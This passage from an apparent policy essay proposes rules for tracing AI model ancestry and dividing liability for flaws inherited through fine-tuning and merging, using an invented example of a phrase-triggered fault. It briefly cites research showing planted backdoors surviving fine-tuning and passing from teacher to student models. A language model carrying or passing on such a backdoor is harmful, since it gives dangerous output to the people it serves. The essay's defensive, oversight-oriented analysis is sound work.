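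A public laboratory, or a private one that the supervisor chooses and pays, would be best placed to run these tests. It should regularly receive models of known ancestry without being told which are related, so that its real error rates can be measured. Model hubs can still do the first screening.

### If a developer cannot show the parents

Some inquiries will end without an answer because the records are missing. A fall-back rule, based on the Basel rule for funds whose holdings a bank cannot determine, could then treat the model as descended from the most strictly regulated of its plausible ancestors.

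For example, a scan might show that a model matches two versions of the same base model equally well, though the EU classes only one of them as posing systemic risk. If the developer cannot show which version it used, the supervisor would apply the duties that come with the systemic-risk version. The developer could have those duties lifted at any time by producing evidence that it used the other version.

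The fall-back rule is compatible with the Constitution, which treats an ambiguous pair of models as independent by default. The Constitution classifies models as related or unrelated, while the rule determines who must take precautions. A supervisor can use both if it records the ancestry as "not shown" and never announces that the model descends from the stricter candidate. The rule should lead only to duties such as testing, because penalties require a finding of fact.

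South Korea has already put a similar burden on developers that apply for public money. According to Asia Business Daily, a company that uses open-source components must demonstrate that it reset the weights and retrained them on its own data. This is reasonable for applicants who knew the condition in advance, but it would be much harsher as a general law.

The rule could hurt honest developers whose sources are undocumented. Suppose Company 3 correctly names B as C's parent, but Company 2 never recorded where B came from and has since closed. Company 3 cannot show C's full ancestry, even though it has kept perfect records of its own work. It is too late to fix this for C, but Company 3 can choose a better-documented parent for its next model, which is the behaviour the rule is meant to encourage.

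Many developers are probably in this position, since most models on Hugging Face name no parent. A developer who started from random weights would have to prove that no parent exists, and may have deleted the early checkpoints to save storage. Upstage could answer its accuser within a day because it had kept its early checkpoints, which small developers often don't do.

Several limits would make the rule fairer. It could apply only to models released after a certain date, and only when a company uses the model in a regulated service or sells it on a large scale. "Plausible" should mean that two different kinds of test support the candidate; otherwise, every undocumented model would count as a descendant of the most dangerous model. A developer should also be able to clear itself, even without records, by letting the laboratory compare its model's weights with the strict candidate's.

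The rule should exclude casual learning from another model's outputs, since otherwise it would cover almost every recent model. It also does little about a model like E if the developer hides the teacher, because a scan of the weights finds no candidate teacher. The supervisor would then have to regulate E based on E's own test results.

### Dividing responsibility for a modified model

Once an inquiry has established that D descends from A, the supervisor knows where a flaw might have come from, but not whether D inherited it. Chang and colleagues stress that finding out requires separate testing. They cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived fine-tuning and others in which backdoors passed from teacher to student, but not every flaw is so persistent.

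Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which everyone who worked on a model shares the duties. The original developer tests the base model in general conditions and publishes the results. A company that modifies the model repeats those tests on the new version, adds tests for its intended use and examines the differences. Small companies could do a lighter version, using standard templates and a short review of likely consequences, but their liability for harm would stay the same.

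The same comparison helps decide who pays for harm. The modifier is responsible if the base model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, and the original developer is responsible if it does. When both contributed, for instance because the modifier made an existing fault worse, Hacker and Holweg would allow them to be jointly and severally liable. The victim could then recover the full amount from either, and the two would divide the cost between themselves.

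This requires a copy of the original model. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers can deposit one. If a developer has not deposited a copy, a new law could presume that the original model was at fault unless the developer proves otherwise. That presumption would give the original developer a reason to preserve evidence, complementing the fall-back rule, which puts pressure on later developers.

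There is a good case for leaving the duties with the last modifier instead. That party is closest to the users, knows what the model is for and can stop distributing it. The original developer often does not know the modification exists. If original developers had to answer for every use of every descendant, many would probably stop publishing weights.

The opposite case relies on a principle from law and economics, that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use it to argue for duties on the developers of base models, since one company can fix a fault at the source and save a thousand others from looking for it. The original developer also has the training records and usually more money. But the principle supports holding the original developer responsible only for faults that already existed in the base model, since no precaution by Company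 1 could stop Company 3 from training on bad data.

### A flaw that passes from A to D

Suppose a member of the public is harmed because a certain phrase makes D give dangerous advice. A laboratory asks each model in the chain 1,000 questions containing the phrase. The figures are invented.

| Model | Dangerous answers | Compared with its parents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | no parent |
| B | 21 | no significant change from A |
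| C | 60 | nearly three times B |
| S | 20 | the same as A |
| D | 41 | about halfway between C and S |

Company 1 introduced the fault, Company 2 passed it on almost unchanged, and Company 3 made it much worse. The hobbyist's merge diluted C's fault but produced a more dangerous model than S. Comparing D only with A would show that the fault had doubled, but not who was responsible. The laboratory needs each intermediate model because, without a copy of B, it could not tell Company 2's contribution from Company 3's.

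If only the last modifier is liable, the victim can claim only against the hobbyist, who may be anonymous and have no money. If only the original developer is liable, Company 1 pays for all the harm, including the part Company 3 added. Under Hacker and Holweg's approach, Company 1 and Company 3 would be jointly liable. A court might split the cost between them roughly equally, since A's rate accounts for about half of D's. The hobbyist contributed by choosing to merge C, but could hardly have discovered a fault that depends on one unknown phrase.

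European law would only partly produce this result. Member states have until December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer. It provides compensation for death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the hobbyist would probably escape liability, but a company that built D into a product would not. Victims of discrimination or defamation have to rely on national law, which often requires them to prove fault.

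Company 3's position under the directive is less certain. Hacker and Holweg argue that a modifier should count as a manufacturer whenever it counts as a new provider under the AI Act. Company 3 used too little compute to cross the EU's one-third threshold, so it would be a manufacturer only if the supervisor also accepted Hacker and Holweg's test of consequences. It could still be liable under national law for failing to take reasonable care.

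The directive also exempts a modifier from liability if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easy to apply to a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a model, so no part is clearly unaffected. A more sensible way to apply the exception is to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change. On the figures above, Company 2 could use this comparison to show that it did not cause the fault.

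Company 2's knowledge would matter too. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 German ruling that Google had to act on defamatory search suggestions once it had learned of them. By the same reasoning, Company 2 could become liable if it had received a warning about A through a register and kept distributing B without testing it. The warning would also count against Company 3 and the hobbyist. Company 1 could limit later claims by quickly publishing a repaired model and a warning, though this would not excuse the original fault.

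Sharing liability according to these comparisons is better than putting all of it on the company at either end of the chain, because each company pays for faults it could have prevented. But the victim should not have to trace the chain first. The company that offered D to the public should pay the claim, then use the lineage record to recover the money from Company 1 and Company 3. If the record is missing, the company that offered D bears the loss, which gives it a strong reason to ask where a model came from before using it.
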